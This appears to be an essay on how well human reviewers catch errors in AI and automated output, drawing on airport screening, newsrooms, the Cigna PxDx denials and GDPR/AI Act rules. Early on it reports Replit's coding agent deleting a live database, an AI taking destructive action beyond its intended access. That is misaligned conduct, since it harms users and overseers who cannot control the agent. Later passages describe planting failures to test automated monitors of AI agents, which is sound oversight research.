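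Commercial AI agents have mostly used cruder methods. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as the agent worked, and none adjusted its requests to the risk of the action. Users can choose which actions skip approval by clicking "always allow", but these permissions accumulate and nothing later narrows them. Replit's coding agent once deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave the agent too much access.

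### Seeded test items

An organisation usually sees only the errors its reviewers catch, so it doesn't know what share of errors they catch. It can measure this by placing known errors, called seeded test items, in the queue. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing the idea in 1964 for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

Airports now do this on a large scale with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

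Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which is the difference between catching 79% of items and catching about 85%.

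However, screeners caught more of the projected threats than the 79% they averaged in covert tests. The projected tests are good for comparing screeners or tracking changes over time, but they overstate how many real threats screeners catch.

It is less clear whether seeding makes people catch more. It should in theory, because people miss fewer targets when they see them more often. But the airport had no comparison group working without projected threats, and the threats were still rare, at 2.9% of bags.

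Measuring one reviewer's catch rate precisely takes many tests. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded items, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of roughly 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 11 percentage points either way. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a 95% interval of 67% to 89%.

| Seeded items | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
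| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

Fifty items are enough to show that a reviewer's catch rate is not close to 100%, but not to distinguish a reviewer who catches 85% from one who catches 75%. Buser and colleagues calculated that an airport comparing its screeners would need an average of 125 tests per screener for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between them, and 481 for 90%. Screeners at the airport they studied averaged 345 tests in half a year, so a manager who retrained or disciplined them based on one month's score would often be responding to chance.

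Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, and 34% showed a visual flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. One common flaw, a threat lying at an odd angle to the rest of the bag, seems to do little damage. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that screeners spotted these threats more easily, but that without the clue they would have missed about 12.8% of the tests instead of 11.7%.

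Familiarity with the threat images could matter more. The airport had about 1,000 images in each of its two libraries and replaced at least 10% a year. Scores rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

For AI queues, the most realistic tests are probably real errors that an earlier reviewer missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio to measure whether a checker shares blind spots with the AI that produced the work. The ratio is the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by the checker's miss rate on independently seeded errors. If it is well above 1, the checker tends to miss the same things as the AI, and a score on the seeded errors will overstate how many of the AI's errors the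 checker catches. To find the miss rate on the AI's own errors, somebody has to check a sample of approved items thoroughly.

Seeded errors take up reviewers' time and could go out if a reviewer approves them, so the system must withhold every seeded item whatever the reviewer decides. A baggage screener who learns that a suspicious bag is not a test may also wrongly conclude that it is safe.

AI companies have begun planting failures to test their automated monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the evaluator Apollo Research did this for Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command measured paid coding testers, who do a different job. *Handoff* proposes planting flaws across all agent activity and counting those that neither monitors nor people find.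 The count would include flaws that were never routed to a reviewer, which matters a lot when less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

### Judgement before verdict

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. To prevent this, the reviewer can record their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation, then decide. A radiologist would rate the mammogram first. A journalist would read the press release and note the main news before opening the suggested alert. A long AI draft may have no verdict to hide, but the reviewer can list the points it should contain before reading it, which also makes omissions easier to spot.

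Ghanem argues that people who read the AI's verdict before forming a view lose their independence from it and become more likely to miss the same errors. The argument is theoretical, and Ghanem doesn't test it on reviewers. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives it some indirect support, since radiologists rated far fewer cases correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Recording a view beforehand would have preserved their own judgement, but they might still have abandoned it once they saw that the AI disagreed. An organisation that asks reviewers to record a view first should count how often they switch and how often the first view was right.

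Requiring the reviewer to do the whole task unaided, even for items the AI got right, can use up most of the time the AI saves. This makes sense for a drug dose or a large payment but won't work for a Reuters alert that a journalist has to approve within seconds.

### Showing evidence

Reviewers can catch more errors when they see the sources as well as the finished text. A link to the exact sentence in a 40-page filing also makes the search faster. Reviewers need to see what changed in an edited version, and what an agent did and was trying to achieve when they check its work.

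Explanations are less dependable. Naito cites research in which explanations of AI answers often failed to reduce automation bias. This may be because a model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. A reviewer persuaded by the explanation still hasn't checked the answer against independent evidence.

Access to evidence isn't always enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident in their checks but missed silent defects, which produce no error. They had run generic checks instead of producing evidence that could reveal the particular fault. For instance, someone might see the usual tests pass but not try the one case that the new code handles wrongly.

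This suggests giving reviewers a more specific job than "approve or reject". For a brief on a company's results, the screen could prompt the reviewer to open the filing and type in the revenue figure before it shows the AI's number. This takes longer than reading the brief, but it is hard to do without checking the filing.

Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a readable record of each task that one agent passes to another, and tools to search and summarise the logs. They also propose testing whether reviewers can use the records of a finished job to reconstruct what happened, why, and where somebody could have intervened. Reviewers who can't do this with plenty of time are unlikely to manage it during live work. Reid and colleagues report no trial of these measures, but an organisation could run the test cheaply before paying for a new review screen.

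### A second reviewer

Two people catch more errors than one only if they miss different things. The chance that both miss an error is

(miss rate of A × miss rate of B) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the same errors are hard for both. Ghanem uses this formula for AI systems that write and check software, but it applies to people as well. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each misses 50% overall. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 25%. In fact they both miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% on average. The second reviewer raises the catch rate from 50% to 59% instead of to 75%.

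Reviewers with different blind spots can do much better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak tested only AI reviewers and didn't count false alarms, which usually rise when any one of several reviewers can object.

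A second reviewer should get extra time instead of a share of the first reviewer's. On the search curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 90% and a time constant of 60 seconds, one reviewer catches 57% of errors in a minute. Two reviewers with half a minute each catch 57% or 58% together. But if one reviewer has already spent 216 seconds and caught 88%, doubling that person's time adds only about two percentage points. A second person with another 216 seconds and unrelated blind spots would raise the total to 98%.

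A second reviewer adds less if each person relies on the other, since people often check less effectively when a reliable check comes before theirs. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision. They should also receive some items that the first reviewer stopped, so that they can't assume every item they receive has already been approved. Reviewing everything twice doubles the labour, and someone has to settle the disagreements.

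### Breaks and rotation

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray screen before they take a break or change tasks. The rule apparently came from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watching for simple signals often began to miss more of them after about 15 minutes. Baggage screening is a more varied task, and studies of it have found a weaker effect.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, randomly assigned airport screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or for the usual 20. Over four months, the 22 people on long sessions caught 85.5% of projected threats and the 19 on the usual sessions caught 85.7%. But the long sessions averaged only 35 minutes, because of interruptions and because tired screeners could stop. The sample was also too small to rule out a drop of about four percentage points.

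Screeners' catch rate fell during long sessions when images came quickly. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study by Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez, in which screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute caught 94% of projected threats at first and 87% after half an hour, so their miss rate roughly doubled. At lower speeds, the catch rate stayed about the same.

In a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), ten-minute breaks reduced distress but made no difference to performance over an hour. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that radiologists reading mammograms mostly improved as they worked through a batch, perhaps because they could look at each image for as long as they needed.

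Breaks are good for the reviewer, and they matter more when the pace is high. Little working time is lost if the reviewer can do other useful work during them. But an organisation that adds breaks and then speeds up the queue to compensate may lose more than it gains. Differences between individual screeners were much larger than the effect of time on the job, so choosing and training reviewers would probably help more than a stricter timetable.

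### Redesigning a queue of 1,000 items

In the earlier example, a reviewer has six hours a day to check 1,000 items, 2% of which contain errors. The reviewer needs ten seconds to open each item, the time constant is 60 seconds and the ceiling is 90%. A reviewer who reads everything has 21.6 seconds per item and catches 3.2 of the 20 errors.

In the redesigned queue, software flags the 100 riskiest items. The reviewer gets those, 16 random items from the other 900, and four seeded tests, mixed without labels. The reviewer spends three minutes on each of these 120 items, and the catch rate for errors in the items they read rises to 85%. The software releases the other 884 items unread. In the first case, we assume the flagged items contain 70% of the errors.

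| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors released |
|---|---|---|
| Before: one reviewer reads all 1,000 quickly | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Redesign, filter flags 70% of errors | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Redesign, filter flags 40% of errors | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Redesign, filter no better than chance | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Redesign with the 70% filter, but the reviewer catches only 35% | 4.9 | 15.1 |
| Reviewers spend three minutes on all 1,000 | 16.9 | 3.1 |

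The filter makes the biggest difference. If it is useless, the redesign does worse than reading everything quickly. For the redesign to do at least as well, the 100 flagged items must contain at least 17% of the errors.

The redesign also assumes that extra time helps. The 35% in the table is the best result for physicians checking AI-drafted replies, and a shorter queue helps much less if the reviewer stays at that level. In that case, better evidence or a different reviewer would help more than extra time.

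Reviewing the random and seeded items takes an hour a day and catches almost no real errors, but it tests both assumptions. Over 60 working days, the reviewer would find about five errors in the 960 random items if the filter worked as planned, and about 16 if it were no better than chance. The 240 seeded items would show the reviewer's catch rate to within about five percentage points, if the seeded errors were as hard to catch as real ones.

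A second person reading the 100 flagged items would add five hours of work and catch between 0.7 and 1.8 more errors a day, depending on how much the two reviewers' blind spots overlap. Giving every item three minutes would take 50 hours a day, or more than eight reviewers. An organisation that can't afford them and can't accept releasing eight errors a day has to produce fewer items.

The table counts every error equally, so the filter could look good while missing the worst ones. If some of the 1,000 items contain drug doses, a fixed rule should send all of those to the reviewer, however low their risk scores.

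## Whether the reviewer can refuse, and who answers for the approval

A fixed rule can require a reviewer to check every drug dose, but the reviewer also has to be able to send one back. A reviewer who expects an argument after each refusal may approve doubtful items even after noticing the problem.

In the earlier example, a released error wastes 600 minutes and a false alarm wastes 5, so the organisation gains by stopping any item with more than about a 0.8% chance of being bad. Suppose the manager complains about every refusal, and the reviewer dislikes this as much as an hour of unpaid work. Having a released error traced back to them is as bad as ten such hours, but that happens only one time in five, so the penalty for releasing a bad item averages out to two hours. This reviewer does best by refusing only items that are more likely than not to be bad. Their catch rate will be much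 lower than the organisation needs, even though their attention and skill haven't changed.

### Learning what not to stop

For *Social Control in the Newsroom*, Breed (1955) interviewed about 120 journalists to study how newspaper staff learned what their employers wanted. Most worked in the northeastern United States, at papers with a circulation of 10,000 to 100,000. Every paper had a "policy", a fairly consistent slant on certain people and issues, which showed mainly in the stories the paper left out, buried or featured. Of 72 staff members below the rank of editor, 42 had more liberal views than their publisher's policy and only three had more conservative ones, but they usually followed the policy anyway.

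Nobody told the reporters what their paper's policy was. They said they learned it "by osmosis", which meant reading their own paper, noticing what editors crossed out and gossiping about the bosses. One reporter wrote a series about hotels that discriminated against Jews. The boss called the reporter in, expressed dislike for the series and said little else. The series never appeared.

Punishment was rare. One editor had fired two people in 12 years, and Breed found only one demotion in his survey, apparently of an acting wire editor, the same job as Mr. Gates's, who had failed to feature a story about a politician the paper favoured. Breed thought fear mattered less than one might expect. Staff liked the work, respected their superiors and wanted promotion. They also saw their job as producing a certain amount of news every day, which left little energy for arguing about objectivity. A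 reviewer with a daily quota of AI outputs could easily come to think the same way.

When a story that went against policy did reach the desk, editors changed it and blamed a lack of time or space. This is another reason to be careful with Mr. Gates's 640 notes about space. As Reese and Ballinger point out, he admitted to White that he preferred stories "slanted to conform to our editorial policies".

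Breed didn't choose the newspapers at random, and the study is about political slant, not accuracy. Few publishers want to print a wrong figure, so a reviewer who stops an invented quotation may meet no resistance. Breed's findings probably apply better to a reviewer who repeatedly delays the output of a tool that management has publicly praised.

Some people in newsrooms could refuse. During his summer on the Peoria copy desk, White edited the columns of Westbrook Pegler, a conservative he disliked. Reese and Ballinger recount that the managing editor noticed the columns getting shorter and asked why. White replied that he was cutting lines that would offend the paper's readers, such as a remark about the Catholic Church. It helped that the paper already accepted this as a reason to cut. The editor accepted the explanation and didn't raise the matter again that summer, though White later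 recognised that his own politics had affected the cuts.

The writer's standing mattered too. A member of the *New York Times* staff doubted that any copy reader there would dare to change a word by Meyer Berger, the paper's star feature writer, though the same copy readers presumably corrected junior reporters routinely.

### Strict bosses and critical reading

Gieber's study of 16 Wisconsin newsrooms offers a small test of whether a strict boss makes reviewers read more critically. He classed four of the newsrooms as "tight shops", with little tolerance of errors, and described supervision at the other twelve as lax.

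At one of the tight papers, the wire editor did well on the things a supervisor could easily see, moving stories quickly and making few style errors. But he called his own operation "mechanical", printed whatever the agency listed as the top news, and handled many lesser stories carelessly.

The only one of the 16 who still read copy for "more than errors" worked in a tight shop, but he was the managing editor and largely supervised himself, so he seems to be weak evidence for supervision. At two of the other tight papers, the wire editor also ran the newsroom. That leaves one subordinate under close supervision, or two if we include a harried editor whose newsroom Gieber calls "tight" in one passage but omits from his list of four tight papers.

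The study can't show much about what supervision does to a reviewer. Authority alone wasn't enough either, since a managing editor at one of the lax newspapers put much of his effort into front-page layout.

Seven of the editors said they rejected or played down gloomy economic stories because their superiors were sensitive to news that might upset local businesses. Gieber nevertheless concluded that pressure from above was generally unimportant, because most editors accepted the paper's leanings as one more detail of the job. This fits Breed's account rather well, since people who have learned what to avoid seldom need a warning.

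### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Fast approval is well documented at the American insurer Cigna. Many states require an insurer's own doctor, whom Cigna calls a medical director, to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepted for that treatment. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial. Medical directors signed these denials in batches, so approving the software's output meant refusing to pay.

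According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. Former employees said the directors saw no patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

Reviewing each claim individually would have defeated the purpose of Cigna's PxDx system. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a director examined the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than an individual review could cost.

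ProPublica doesn't report what happened to a director who declined to sign. But the directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, so anyone who stopped to open a file would have looked slower.

Cigna (2023) objected to "media misrepresentations" and called PxDx a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors. In a fuller reply, Cigna said the process involves no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after the patient has had the treatment. According to Cigna, software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. Cigna also said that medical directors review the mismatches and have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to its clients.

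Some of this fairly corrects the idea that Cigna treats all claims this way, though ProPublica hadn't said that. But the 94% figure doesn't answer the complaint about the directors, because software paid those claims without them. Neither Cigna nor ProPublica says how many mismatches a director examined and then decided to pay, which would be a more useful figure. Whether PxDx counts as AI also makes little difference here, since a doctor can sign a batch without reading it whatever kind of software produced it.

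Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the company argued that its medical directors did make the decisions because they used the system. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the insurance plans. He added that doctors couldn't even oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged.

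A judge at that stage generally has to assume that the allegations are true, so this was not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, lost their claims about PxDx because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that it had not used the system on them. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for the unpaid benefits, but allowed them to try again.

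In its formal answer to the suit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### What counts as human involvement in law

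Drozd had to interpret insurance plans and a Californian law about doctors. European courts have faced a more general version of the same problem under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but they can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

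Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by employing someone just to click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage. If the former employees described PxDx correctly, Cigna's directors would probably not meet the requirements for a reviewer, because they had the authority but not the patients' records.

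In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The relevant evidence is therefore how often the final decision departs from the machine's output, though the court didn't say what rate would be enough.

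Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said that employees on its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found the review little more than symbolic and noted that Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. A company in Uber's position therefore needs evidence of who reviewed a case and what they contributed.

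The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. So the organisation needs to keep evidence of how reviewers reached their decisions, which a log of approvals doesn't provide.

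Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

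A provider can meet much of Article 14 with documents and a working stop button. Article 26 addresses the reviewer's situation more directly because it requires the reviewer to have authority, which a person who gets into trouble for pressing the button arguably lacks. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review, and nor does the exemption for AI-written text that an editor has reviewed. None of the European or British tests requires an organisation to measure its reviewers' catch rate.

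### Someone to blame or someone to appeal to

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that adding a human reviewer can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them, and that their presence makes flawed systems look acceptable. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to put both to public review before adopting the system.

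In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. When something goes wrong, the nearest person takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Defenders of human review reply that without a person, there is nobody to appeal to. A named doctor with the power to pay the claim can read the patient's letter and reconsider, which a table of diagnosis codes can't do. The GDPR's right to human intervention is based on much the same idea.

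The coding testers and the physicians let most of the planted errors through, which fits Green's doubts about people's ability to check. Patent examiners, who have hours for each application and refuse about a third of them, fit those doubts less well. People can provide real oversight, but it is expensive, and organisations often adopt automation to avoid that expense.

The Cigna case supports Green's point about legitimacy. Where state law required a doctor's review, the directors' signatures let the company refuse claims on medical grounds, and Cigna later cited their role in its defence. Drozd didn't accept that defence, so a reviewer's presence won't always protect a system from challenge. But Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade when ProPublica wrote about it. One case can't show how often human review has this effect.

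The evidence on blame is mixed. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, an outcome close to what Elish describes. Federal investigators had blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency.

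In the Cigna cases, however, the patients sued the companies, not the medical directors, although ProPublica had published several directors' names. One likely reason is that the company owed the patients duties under their insurance plans and could afford to compensate them. Who gets blamed seems to depend a good deal on the kind of legal case that follows.

Blaming reviewers more heavily could make them refuse more often. In the calculation at the start of this section, a reviewer who expected to answer for every released error, instead of one in five, would refuse any item with more than a 10% chance of being bad. But this works only for items they already doubt, so it wouldn't have put the patient's file in front of a Cigna director.

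Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency that Cigna refused to cover. A named medical director had signed the denial letter, but the same director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. He then requested an independent review. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

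He won because he persisted until someone who didn't work for Cigna read the file; the name on the letter hardly helped him. One Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. According to figures from the chair of a congressional committee in a ProPublica follow-up, patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. PxDx is a different process, and 80% is not the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if PxDx appeals succeeded as often, they would correct only about 4 in 100 denials.

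The defenders therefore have a good argument for independent appeals, but it is weaker for a final reviewer, who usually doesn't hear from the person affected and may not have the file.

### Signs of ceremonial review

Outsiders can rarely watch a reviewer work, but an organisation's records often show whether the reviewer can actually refuse. Each of the signs below could have an innocent explanation, so one alone proves little.

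| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers overrule refusals, or hold them against the reviewer | Follow the last 20 refusals and find out what happened to each item and to the reviewer's appraisal | The reviewer was wrong about those items |
| Targets cover only speed | Work out whether a reviewer who stops a bad item falls behind | Someone measures quality separately, for example with seeded test items |
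| Nobody records reasons | Look for notes that mention something specific to the item | Routine approvals may not need a note, though refusals do |
| No outcome ever changes | Compare the items as they arrived with the versions that went out | Nearly all the items were good |

When a reviewer never stops or corrects an item, arithmetic can help rule out luck as the explanation. Suppose random checks show that 2% of items are bad, and the organisation believes its reviewer catches half of them. The reviewer should then stop or correct about one item in 100. The chance of 300 items in a row passing untouched is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and for 1,000 items it is about 1 in 23,000. Well before 1,000 items have passed untouched, the organisation should suspect that its reviewer catches far less than half of the bad ones.

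A low number of overruled refusals is harder to interpret. Managers may respect the reviewer's judgement, or reviewers may have learned which items not to stop, as the journalists Breed studied did. Asking reviewers may not settle which, since many of those journalists didn't think of themselves as following orders. An organisation could instead plant an error in an output that a senior manager wants urgently, and another of the same kind in a routine output. If reviewers regularly stop the routine output and pass the urgent one, they can see the error but don't feel free to refuse.
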